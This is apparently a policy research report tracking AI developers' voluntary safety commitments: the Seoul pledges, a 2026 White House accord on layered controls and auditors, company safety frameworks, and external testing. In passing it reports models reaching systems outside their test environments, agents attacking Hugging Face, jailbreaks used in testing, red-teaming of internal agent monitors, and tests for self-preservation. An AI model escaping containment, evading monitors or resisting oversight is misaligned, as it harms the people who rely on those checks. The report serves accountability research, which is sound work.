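The Seoul signatories had until the French summit of February 2025 to publish their safety frameworks, whereas none of the earlier White House rounds set a deadline for companies to produce anything. The Seoul deadline was tied to the summit rather than to a fixed date, so the companies would have had more time if France had postponed it.

Under the text from the UK and Republic of Korea governments, a company commits to fairly demanding risk management. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, explains how it chose them, gives concrete examples, and monitors how close its models are to reaching them. It also describes the measures that would keep risk below the thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. If no measure can keep the risk below the thresholds, it promises not to develop or deploy the model.

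Of the three pledges, only Seoul includes a promise to hold a model back, so on paper it is the strongest. In practice, much depends on the thresholds, which each company sets for itself. The governments ask companies to take advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", but nobody outside the company has to approve the thresholds. A company could set them so high that no model would reach them for years and still comply. Thresholds too vague to check would be worse, and the text guards against those by stating that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

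The Seoul commitments are weaker on outside checks. Risk assessments should consider results from independent evaluators "as appropriate", and companies must explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing risks and checking whether the company follows its framework, so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so. Companies may also withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. They should still share more detailed information with trusted parties such as their home governments.

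The signatories reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, but promised to announce any such change publicly and give reasons. This gives anyone checking later revisions a definite test, because a signatory that changes its framework without explanation breaks the promise.

The Seoul commitments also extended the practice beyond the United States. The first sixteen signatories included Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral from France, Cohere from Canada and Zhipu from China.

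### From Paris to an unpublished framework

The table has no row for the Paris summit of February 2025, which served as the deadline for the Seoul commitments but seems to have produced no joint text from developers on severe risks. The EU Code followed that summer.

In New Delhi a year later, governments and companies made separate statements. MeriTalk contrasts the governments' declaration, which supports "industry-led voluntary measures", with the safety-focused one from Bletchley. No company made a commitment under the New Delhi declaration, so it produces no company-events. The developers separately promised to share aggregated data on how people use AI and to improve testing across languages. These promises are only loosely about safety, so a strict coder could leave the row out even after confirming it.

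The August 2026 framework might matter a lot, but outsiders cannot read it. Nolan reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met at the White House on 4 August and agreed to a voluntary arrangement for government review. A developer may hand over a model for up to 30 days before release, and reports suggest that its own employees would have limited access to the model during that time. If that is right, the arrangement is far more intrusive than anything the companies signed in 2023.

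Its terms remain unclear even to part of the industry. According to Nolan's source, the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but the administration hasn't clearly defined either condition. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, seem to be excluded. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, objected, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." The secrecy is also a problem for record-keeping, because nobody can check whether a promise was kept without knowing its scope and who signed it.

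### The four layers of the Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document, one page of it signatures, that calls for four layers of controls and audits.

The first layer consists of internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended. These controls cover risks such as hacking and biological and chemical threats, and they should stop models from breaking into technical systems. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal. An outside auditor or evaluator independently assesses the same controls. An independent board committee oversees this work, receives reports from everyone involved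 and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

If a model in training starts probing another company's server, the controls should raise an alarm. The internal team should make sure that the alarm works and that engineers close the gap. The outside assessor should be able to tell whether the alarm is reliable or just happened to sound. If managers would rather ignore the finding, the committee can require them to act on it. Corporate finance has a similar design, in which companies don't rely on an accounts department to vouch for its own figures. As Mascellino points out, the hacking clause was a response to disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that models had reached systems outside their test environments.

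Unlike the 2023 promise on testing, the controls apply during training as well as deployment, so a company can't avoid them by keeping a model in-house. But the Accord sets no threshold at which a company must stop. Problems must be "remediated", and the company decides what that means. No layer requires publication. The auditor's findings go to the board, whereas the 2023 text promised a public report on each significant model.

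The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes them as saying that, whether or not anyone requires it, "each of our companies are committed to doing this". That sentence helps a coder classify the accord, because the list of layers is worded as what companies "should" do.

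All six signatories had joined an earlier pledge in the table, so the Accord extended the commitments of companies already in the record. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed in July 2023, Nvidia that September, and xAI at Seoul. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Amazon's founder and two Palantir executives attended the meeting without signing. All three companies had signed the White House text in 2023. They may have disagreed with the Accord, or the White House may only have wanted a short list, so a coder should leave their cells blank rather than record a refusal.

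Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as able to deal with bad actors, but not the Federal Trade Commission. That is awkward for the Cato Institute's defence of the Accord, which relied on the Commission to punish broken promises. The omission does not reduce the Commission's powers, but it suggests that the White House was not counting on it.

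*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) later reported, in mid-October, that the task force had adopted its charter. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026), a Czech news report, says that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, heads the task force and that its purpose is to coordinate federal efforts to keep America in the lead. That purpose gives the task force at best a mixed interest in finding that the leading companies broke their pledges.

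### The December milestones

On 3 December 2026 the task force met the six signatories and gave them dates. The reports list SpaceX instead of xAI, the name used in the Accord, but both refer to Elon Musk's AI business. Coding them as separate signatories would wrongly add a seventh company to the record.

CNA (2026) quotes much of the White House statement, which makes it possible to separate the government's words from the reporter's.

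| Milestone | Deadline | Verb | Whose verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team | 31 December 2026 | "agreed to" | CNA |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | "agreed to" | CNA |
| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 | "agreed to" | CNA |
| Have minimum internal standards for controls in place | 31 January 2027 | "committed to" | White House |
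| Board committee meets to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | "will aim to" | White House |

The verb in each pledge determines what counts as breaking it. A company that has no minimum standards on 1 February 2027 will have broken its commitment, but one whose board committee first meets in March may not have, because it promised only to aim for January and outsiders can rarely prove that a company didn't try. The coding rules group "will aim to" with "intend to", so the entry needs a flag. The evidence for the December deadlines is less complete. The words "form an internal team and hire an external auditor" are the White House's, but "agreed to" is CNA's, and the original verb may have been firmer or softer.

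By the next day, other reports no longer made this distinction. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) describes "firm deadlines" throughout. *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the companies promised to establish the committees by 31 January, which is different from holding a meeting. The News International also mentions roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity. CNA does not report these, so they should stay out of the record until an official page confirms them.

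The first deadline came 28 days after the meeting (own arithmetic). That is very little time to choose an auditor from scratch, although Anthropic and OpenAI already had outside evaluators at work. Those evaluators may not be enough, because the Accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator" while the milestone mentions only an auditor. OpenAI's November agreements may meet the deadline if the White House was just abbreviating, but they probably don't if it meant "auditor" strictly.

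The controls are also only partly defined. They should monitor models "around critical areas", but 凤凰网 reports that nobody has yet fully defined those areas. Of the five milestones, only the process for internal controls requires an announcement. If a company hired an auditor before the end of the year but didn't announce it, an outside observer could not distinguish it from a company that had hired none.

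### Precision, deadlines and verification

The three main texts are specific about different things. The 2023 commitments specify dangers to test for and documents to publish. The Seoul commitments specify what a company's own rules must contain. The Accord specifies who inside and outside the company should check the controls, but gives almost no detail about what they should look for or what result would be unacceptable.

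The Seoul commitments do best on deadlines because they had a due date from the start and the public could check whether a company had published a framework. The 2023 commitments took effect immediately and were to last until regulation replaced them, so a company that hadn't yet acted could always claim to be working on it. The Accord had the same weakness for its first 65 days (own calculation), until the December meeting.

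The milestones are harder to rank on verification. The public can check the 2023 and Seoul promises where they require documents, and researchers have done so, but a document shows only what a company claims to do. An auditor under the Accord could in principle examine whether the alarms work and whether engineers fixed the last failure, which is much closer to what people want to know. However, the public may never learn what the auditor finds. Combining the Accord's outside assessor with the public reporting of 2023 would solve much of this problem, but none of the milestones includes both.

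### The dispute over who counts as an auditor

The Accord requires an independent assessor, but Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that it leaves open who may do the work, what independence requires and how assessors should handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could then keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Her examples include a firm that helps design a company's controls and later assesses them, and an assessor who accepts a narrow scope and writes a favourable report that customers mistake for a general endorsement.

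Desai has a commercial interest in this argument because, as her article discloses, she runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI assessments. Her proposals include minimum qualifications and, where appropriate, accreditation. Both would probably bring business to firms like hers and could keep out small research groups that know more about AI than about auditing. Still, the gap she describes is real. Business Standard's *US AI accord* also notes that the Accord establishes no common auditor or single testing method.

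No defender seems to have answered Desai directly. Their best reply predates her article by 38 days (own arithmetic). On the day of the signing, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters, "It is that this is a start." On this view, the companies will work out the missing definitions at the regular meetings they agreed to hold. The Cato Institute sees the companies' freedom to choose their auditors as an advantage. There is also a practical case for waiting, because if the White House had written a definition in September, it might have excluded either experts on model behaviour or professional auditors. Desai accepts that each group brings something necessary and that neither is automatically qualified to assess everything.

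That is a reasonable defence of a text signed in September, but the December timetable weakens it. The companies have to hire an auditor by 31 December, a month before their minimum standards for internal controls are due. An auditor who starts on time will therefore either wait for the companies to finish the standards or help write them. Helping would create the conflict of interest that Desai warns about.

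## Safety frameworks published by the companies themselves

The twenty Seoul signatories had until the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025, to publish their safety frameworks. Twelve had published one by December 2025. Seven of those twelve published their first framework in February 2025, and no company that clearly missed the deadline seems to have published one since.

### What a framework contains

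A framework links test results to safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has two thresholds for each kind of danger it covers. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI must have safeguards in place before release, and if it reaches "Critical", OpenAI also needs them during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, announced that its Astra model was the first to reach Critical, in this case for hacking. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

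METR, which introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, compared the twelve published ones in December 2025 and found nine common elements. The last column below is derived from METR's lists of which frameworks contain each element.

| Element | What the company sets out | Policies with it, of 12 | Missing from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Which abilities would make a model too dangerous without new safeguards | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
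| Model weight security | How it protects the model's files from theft | 11 | Naver |
| Deployment mitigations | How it stops people from misusing a released model | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When it will hold back a release | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | When it will stop building a model | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Full capability elicitation | How it makes sure that tests bring out everything a model can do | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
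| Timing and frequency of evaluations | When and how often it tests | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Accountability | Who oversees whether it follows the policy | 12 | None |
| Updates | How it will revise the policy | 12 | None |

The frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft contain all nine elements, while Cohere's contains only four. Every company promises oversight and updates, which are fairly easy to promise because METR accepts an intention as enough.

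Full elicitation is the rarest element, and without it the others can be useless. Suppose a company sets a sensible threshold for help with biological weapons, then asks its model a few direct questions and records the refusals. A determined user might get much more help from the same model by rephrasing the questions or giving it better tools. The company would conclude that the model is below the threshold and would not apply any of the safeguards it promised.

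METR's table records whether a framework contains an element, not how strong that element is. It credits xAI with thresholds, for example, although xAI describes them as ones it "may utilize". The frameworks also cover different dangers. The most common are biological weapons, hacking and the automation of AI research, but Meta's framework leaves out automated research, while Google DeepMind's adds harmful manipulation and models that pursue their own goals. Cohere's covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, but most of these harms are not the catastrophic kind that the Seoul text was meant to address.

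### First publications and revisions

The table below separates each company's first framework from its later versions. A dagger (†) marks a date that needs checking against the company's own page before use. From here on, we calculated all totals, shares and intervals ourselves unless we name a source.

| Developer | Framework | First published | Revisions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 19 September 2023 | 15 October 2024; 31 March and 14 May 2025; 24 February, 2 April, 29 April, 26 May and 8 July 2026 |
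| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 18 December 2023 | 15 April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024† | February 2025†; September 2025† |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | 2024 | 2026 |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | 2024† | None |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 | By July 2026 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2025 | February 2026 |
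| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 | None |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | February 2025, as a draft | August 2025† |
| Nvidia | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | February 2025 | None |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | February 2025 | None |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | February 2025 | None |

The table shows 12 first publications and 15 revisions, eight of them by Anthropic. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) also covers twelve developers, so the number of first publications up to then is fairly certain. The number of revisions is much less certain, because Zhu's collection has 31 labelled versions and therefore 19 revisions, which suggests that the table misses about four.

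The dates also mean slightly different things. OpenAI printed a date on both versions of its framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) and *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the date each version took effect. Under the current policy, Anthropic must publish a new version on or before that date, so its recent dates are the latest possible publication dates. The February 2025 dates come from Zhu, and the month is precise enough for what follows.

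Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, but the table shows only ten. Either Naver and Magic revised their frameworks that year and the sources used here don't record it, or 12 is the number of companies that had a framework by the end of the year. A forecaster would need to know which is true before using 12 as the number of companies active in a typical year.

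### What happened at the Paris deadline

Seven companies (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI) published their first framework between 13 January and 11 March 2025, from four weeks before the two-day summit to four weeks after it. Only five had done so in the previous sixteen months. At that rate, fewer than one company would have published its first framework in a period of this length.

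Some of the seven may have finished shortly before the summit opened. METR first posted its list of frameworks on 8 February, and the list's description names Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI alongside three companies that had published earlier. But METR could have edited that description later, so it isn't enough to determine whether each company finished a few days before or after the deadline.

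The window looks just as unusual when measured by how many signatories without a framework published one. When it opened, 15 of the eventual 20 signatories had no framework. Seven of them published one within eight weeks, and the other eight published none that METR would accept in the following nine months.

Nvidia looks at first like an exception, a company that missed the deadline and published its framework later. Around mid-March 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed eleven published frameworks and named Nvidia among the signatories that had not yet published the one they promised. By December, METR had added Nvidia's framework as the twelfth.

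Judging by Zhu's dates, METR probably listed Nvidia's framework late. Zhu dates seven companies' first frameworks to February 2025. Six of those companies signed the pledge at Seoul in May 2024, so the seventh must have joined later. Only Nvidia and Magic joined later and published a framework, and Magic's appears to date from 2024, which leaves Nvidia. Nvidia may have written its framework in February and posted it in the spring, but it had little reason to delay publishing it if it was finished in the month of the deadline.

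METR's spring list gives xAI's document as "Risk Management Framework (Draft)", and the word "Draft" was gone by December. If a draft doesn't satisfy a promise to publish a framework, xAI missed the deadline by about six months. Counting the draft as a publication seems right for a record of announcements, since anyone could read and criticise it. OpenAI called its first version a beta, and nobody seems to have argued that it didn't count. Someone checking whether companies kept their promises could reasonably be stricter.

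Few, if any, of the signatories that missed the deadline delivered a framework later. The most likely count is none of eight. It would be one of nine if Nvidia was late, and two of ten if xAI's draft also doesn't count as meeting the deadline.

Eight companies are too few to show that signatories never publish late. If each had an independent 30% chance of publishing a framework after the deadline, there would still be about a 6% chance that none did (0.7^8). It is safer to conclude that a signatory without a framework a month after the deadline was much less likely to publish one than it had been a month before the deadline.

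The cause of the burst is harder to establish because the deadline was the summit itself, so the effect of a due date can't be separated from the effect of ministers and reporters all paying attention to AI that week. Google DeepMind already had a framework and didn't need to publish anything new to meet the deadline, yet it seems to have published a revision the same month. This is weak evidence that the summit would have led companies to publish even without a deadline.

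The deadline may also have changed only when companies published, not whether they did. Amazon and Microsoft might have published by the summer anyway, and the eight others might never have intended to. If so, a deadline is very useful for predicting when companies will publish but of little use for predicting how many will keep the promise, which depends more on who signed.

### The signatories without a framework

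METR's December 2025 list names six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. METR lists IBM and Samsung separately because each had published something it didn't accept as a framework.

IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices, which METR doesn't consider a framework for managing severe risks. METR seems right, because if such a summary counted, any company with a page about responsible AI would already have met the commitment when it made it.

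Samsung's case is harder to decide. It published a safety framework for on-device AI, which runs on a phone or other gadget instead of in a data centre. METR doesn't explain why it leaves this framework out, but the likely reason is that nobody expects the most severe risks to come from models small enough for a phone. One argument for including it is that a company that mainly builds small models can hardly write a framework about large ones. Another is that METR accepts Cohere's framework, which has only four of the nine elements.

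Where one draws this line changes the share of signatories that delivered quite a lot.

| What counts as delivering | Signatories, of 20 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any document on AI safety governance, including IBM's and Samsung's | 14 | 70% |
| A framework on METR's list | 12 | 60% |
| A framework with capability thresholds | 9 | 45% |
| A framework with thresholds and conditions for halting both development and deployment | 6 | 30% |

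The 60% figure is best for questions about publication, because METR judged all twenty companies the same way and readers can check the list. But in the Seoul text, the companies also committed to set thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they can't contain, so the 30% figure better matches what they signed. A forecaster who uses 60% as the chance that a company keeps a promise "in full" will be far too optimistic.

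American signatories are also more likely to have a framework on METR's list. Nine of the eleven do (all except IBM and Inflection), compared with three of the nine from elsewhere (Cohere, G42 and Naver). Such lists are biased towards English, which may explain part of the difference. Three of the six non-American companies without a listed framework are Chinese, and METR's spring list pointed readers to an article on how China's own AI Safety Commitments mirror the Seoul text. Zhipu may well have made its promises at home and seen no need to repeat them in English.

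A company that signed the EU's Code of Practice may have a safety framework that it has shared with the EU's AI Office but not published. In a record of public promises, the company still counts as not having kept its Seoul promise, which was to publish the framework.

There is little sign that developers without a safety framework published one in 2026. They had more reason to do so than at any time since the Paris summit, because laws in California and the EU had begun to require frameworks from some developers. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies were publishing and updating fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, but the five it names (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) all had one already. Zhu's collection, which runs to at least July 2026, also includes only twelve developers.

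None of the eight companies therefore seems to have published a first framework in 2026. The evidence is weaker than for 2025, because neither source set out to check each company. If the finding holds, the legal deadlines led companies that already had frameworks to write more, while the Seoul deadline led other companies to publish their first.

### Why revisions sped up, and why they are not new commitments

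No company has revised its framework as often as Anthropic. Its own changelog gives the dates and the changes.

| Version | In effect from | Days since previous | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | – | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 392 | New thresholds, less prescriptive testing rules |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 167 | New weapons threshold; AI research threshold split in two |
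| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 44 | More kinds of insider excluded from the security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 286 | Complete rewrite |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 37 | Clearer threshold for automated AI research |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 27 | A trust gains powers over outside reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 27 | Revised threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 43 | Five changes, mostly to risk reports |

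The four revisions of Anthropic's safety framework up to version 3.0 came 222 days apart on average, and the next four came about 34 days apart. On 19 November 2026, METR still listed version 3.4 as the newest, 134 days after it took effect. Anthropic had gone from 3.0 to 3.4 in the same number of days, so a forecast that extrapolated that pace in July would have wrongly predicted about four more versions by mid-November.

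The most likely explanation for the spring burst of revisions is ordinary editing after a rewrite. Anthropic (2026) describes version 3.1 as a response to readers who had found passages in 3.0 unclear. If so, the burst is weak evidence of how often the company makes new promises, and a similar one may follow the next rewrite.

Across the industry the acceleration is also less clear than the total suggests.

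| Year | First publications | Revisions by Anthropic | Revisions by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2025 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| 2026 | 0 | 5 | 3 |

The table's count of revisions rose from six in 2025 to eight in 2026 because Anthropic's rose from two to five. The other companies' revisions fell from four to three, but the roughly four missing revisions could easily reverse that fall, and Meta's undated update may belong in 2025, so the table can't show whether those companies sped up or slowed down. First publications stopped, and a chart that combined them with revisions would hide the lack of new companies.

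A stronger reason not to count each revision as a new commitment is that the revisions differ in substance. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic alongside its board, the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers. Version 3.3 mostly adjusted a definition and the rules for updates between reports. Version 2.2 amended a single footnote, so that the security standard no longer had to hold against sophisticated insiders.

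Version 3.4 adds one requirement and loosens others, so counting it as one new safety commitment would be misleading. Anthropic must now disclose when it has removed material from a public risk report, although it notes that its previous report already did so. It now has to show the full, unredacted report to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance. It also narrowed the threshold for automated AI research, so that a large speed-up from AI tools doesn't cross it if overall progress stays constant or slows. There are arguments for each change. For example, Anthropic reduced the required readership because, it says, some of the information is too sensitive to spread widely in a growing company.

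Much of version 3.0, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes as a substantial update, doesn't bind Anthropic. It sets out the company's own plans alongside more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. Under the grammatical test from the coding rules, those recommendations don't count as commitments. The version also introduces Frontier Safety Roadmaps. The promise to publish the roadmaps and grade progress against them is a commitment, but the goals in them, which Anthropic calls "not hard commitments", are not.

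Counting versions can also miss promises. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised, without issuing a new version of its policy, to write a report on the risk of sabotage by each later frontier model clearly more capable than that one. It published the report for Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0. The September 2026 promise of embedded evaluators, probably the most demanding of the year, fell in the 134 days without a revision. A count of versions would include the four issued after the February rewrite but omit the September promise, which matters more.

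OpenAI has revised its safety framework less often than Anthropic, publishing two versions to Anthropic's nine. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced version 2, which came 484 days after the beta and has stronger requirements for reducing risk. The number of versions is a poor measure of how committed each company is to safety.

When new laws required OpenAI to explain its practices, the company published a separate Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). It relates OpenAI's practices to California's law and the EU Code, and leaves the Preparedness Framework in place as the foundation. Anthropic had done much the same with its compliance framework in December 2025. Such documents need their own type of row because, although they are new publications, they largely describe how a company meets duties it already has. xAI's document of 30 December 2025 may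 be another example, so the table of dates doesn't count it as a revision.

OpenAI may be preparing a bigger change to its Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the document. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing thresholds largely first set out in 2023. Two weeks after the August announcement, OpenAI was still using the April 2025 version to decide that Astra was Critical. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the new version by early December 2026, so the announcement belongs in the record as a plan, and the new version should get a row when it is published.

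## External testing, audits and embedded evaluators

A company that follows its own safety framework still runs most of the tests and judges the results itself. Allowing outsiders to test or audit is a different kind of commitment, and its value depends mostly on what they may see and what they may publish. The table below records both and separates promises from work that has started.

The table lists each promise by the date it became public. It lists work by the date of the first public evidence, often a published result, so the work usually began earlier than the listed date. It includes tests of a single model only if they were the first of their kind. A dagger (†) marks a provisional row.

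| Date | Who gave access to whom | Access to what | Right to publish | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI to ARC Evals (now METR) | Early versions of GPT-4 | Not established | Work |
| June 2023† | Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to the UK government | "Early or priority" access to models | Not established | Promise |
| August 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic to the US AI Safety Institute | New models before and after release | Not established | Promise |
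| November 2024 | Anthropic to the US and UK institutes | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | US institute published results | Work |
| August 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic to each other | Several models | Both published results | Work |
| 28 October 2025 | Anthropic to METR | Drafts of a risk report, with evidence | METR published a review | Work |
| 12 March 2026 | Anthropic to METR | Unredacted risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 | METR published a review | Work |
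| 26 March 2026 | Anthropic to one METR employee | Some internal monitoring and security systems | METR published a summary | Work |
| 8 May 2026 | Anthropic to METR | Unpublished material behind another risk report | METR published a critical review | Work |
| 19 May 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to METR | Internal models and unpublished evidence | Companies approved which unpublished evidence appeared | Work |
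| 26 August 2026 | OpenAI to METR | Evidence on its agents' attack on Hugging Face | METR published a report | Work |
| 12 September 2026 | Anthropic to unnamed evaluators | Access comparable to an employee's | Not settled | Promise |
| 12 September 2026 | OpenAI to unnamed evaluators | "Employee-like access" | Not settled | Promise |
| 18 September 2026 | Anthropic to Accenture's Faculty | Models and their safeguards | Not settled | Evaluator named |
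| 15 October 2026 | Anthropic to six METR employees | Roughly what its own risk teams see | No veto, limited redactions | Work |
| 15 October 2026 | Anthropic to SecureBio | One chapter of a risk report | Only with approval | Work |
| 5 November 2026 | Anthropic to METR | Internal research data and staff interviews | Conclusions free, evidence open to redaction | Work, separate from the pledge |
| 16 November 2026 | OpenAI to Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | Selected models, data and staff | After redaction | Agreements signed |

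Companies made seven promises on three dates, counting each company's promise separately. None was made between August 2024 and September 2026, but eight of the rows for work fall in that period. Anthropic in particular gave METR more and more access during those two years, so counting only promises would wrongly suggest that outside access had stalled.

### The first tests and the agreements with governments

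OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. One of the testers was ARC Evals, which became METR in December 2023. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had left OpenAI in 2022, partly because she thought a neutral organisation should develop such tests, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*.

ARC Evals never had the final version of GPT-4, so its results were for a somewhat different model from the one the public got. It also couldn't fine-tune the versions it had, that is, train them further to bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss.

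In June 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the UK "early or priority access" to their models. This promise is weaker than it sounds, because the "or" means a company could keep it by giving priority access to a model that is already on sale.

The American agreements were clearer about timing. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic signed them in August 2024, allowing the US AI Safety Institute to test new models before and after release. OpenAI's commitment was partly a repeat, since Altman had already announced early access to the company's next major model, according to The Decoder.

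The agreements led to their first published result about three months later, from a joint test by the American and British institutes of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on biology, hacking and software development. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the model completed 90% of the hacking tasks below expert level and 36% of those at apprentice level. The testers also used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) to obtain answers that its safeguards should have blocked.

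The Trump administration later turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2025, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* described continuing work with both governments. A coder should log this as the continuation of an earlier commitment, since a change in the partner's name doesn't create a new one.

By then outside testers were getting versions of models closer to those the public would use. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given assessors both early versions and final launch candidates of its o3 model. It named METR and Apollo Research among those assessors. Both were also among the four assessors it announced in November 2026, and by that point they had been testing its models for more than a year.

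### Tests by a rival and reviews by METR

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models. Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ* reports that Anthropic looked for flattery, self-preservation and support for dangerous actions, and found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more worrying than o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI tested, among other things, whether Claude models resisted jailbreaks and how often they made things up. In TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba raised the broader question of how the industry sets a standard for safety and collaboration.

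A rival developer has the skill to find flaws and little reason to play them down, but cooperation between rivals can easily break down. Earlier that month, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools over a possible breach of its terms of use.

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reasoning as well as its models. In its risk reports, Anthropic makes a case for how likely its models are to cause serious harm. METR (2025) reviewed the first such report after seeing drafts and supporting evidence. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of the next report, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, according to METR (2026). Reviewing a risk report is closer to auditing than testing a model is, because the reviewer checks a claim the company has made, but there is still no agreed standard for these reviews.

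METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found several new vulnerabilities. This looks a lot like embedded evaluation, which Anthropic didn't promise until almost six months later.

The review of 8 May is the best evidence that METR could publish bad news. Anthropic had written a report assessing the risk that AI would automate its own research, and METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. The report relied on a staff survey that METR thought too small and too loosely worded to prove much. It also overlooked the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before automating it completely. Six months later, METR estimated that something like this was happening.

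METR (2025) had also planned to assess whole companies instead of one model at a time, and to combine the results into an industry report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR tested internal models and could read their chains of thought, the working text a model produces before it answers. It then wrote each company a private report. The companies could decide which unpublished evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control (METR, 2026).

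Four competing companies accepted the same outside review for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), although no law required it. The redactions seem to have had little effect on the report's conclusions. METR stated that the companies had withheld nothing important to those conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

The May report is also Meta's only row in the table and one of two for Google, the other being the British promise of 2023. METR's *Featured Research* names xAI among the companies that have provided access and tokens (free use of their models), but this support isn't a promise to accept METR's findings. The table lists no embedded evaluators for Google, Meta, xAI or Nvidia. Those blanks are best treated as unknown, rather than coded as "none", until each company's own announcements have been checked.

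### From pledge to evaluator

Amodei and Altman made their pledges on the same day, 12 September 2026, which gives a rare chance to compare how long their companies took to act.

| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| First evaluator named | 18 September (6 days) | 16 November (65 days), or 13 November (62 days) by Transluce's page |
| First evaluator with employee-like access | 15 October (33 days) | None by late November, according to critics |

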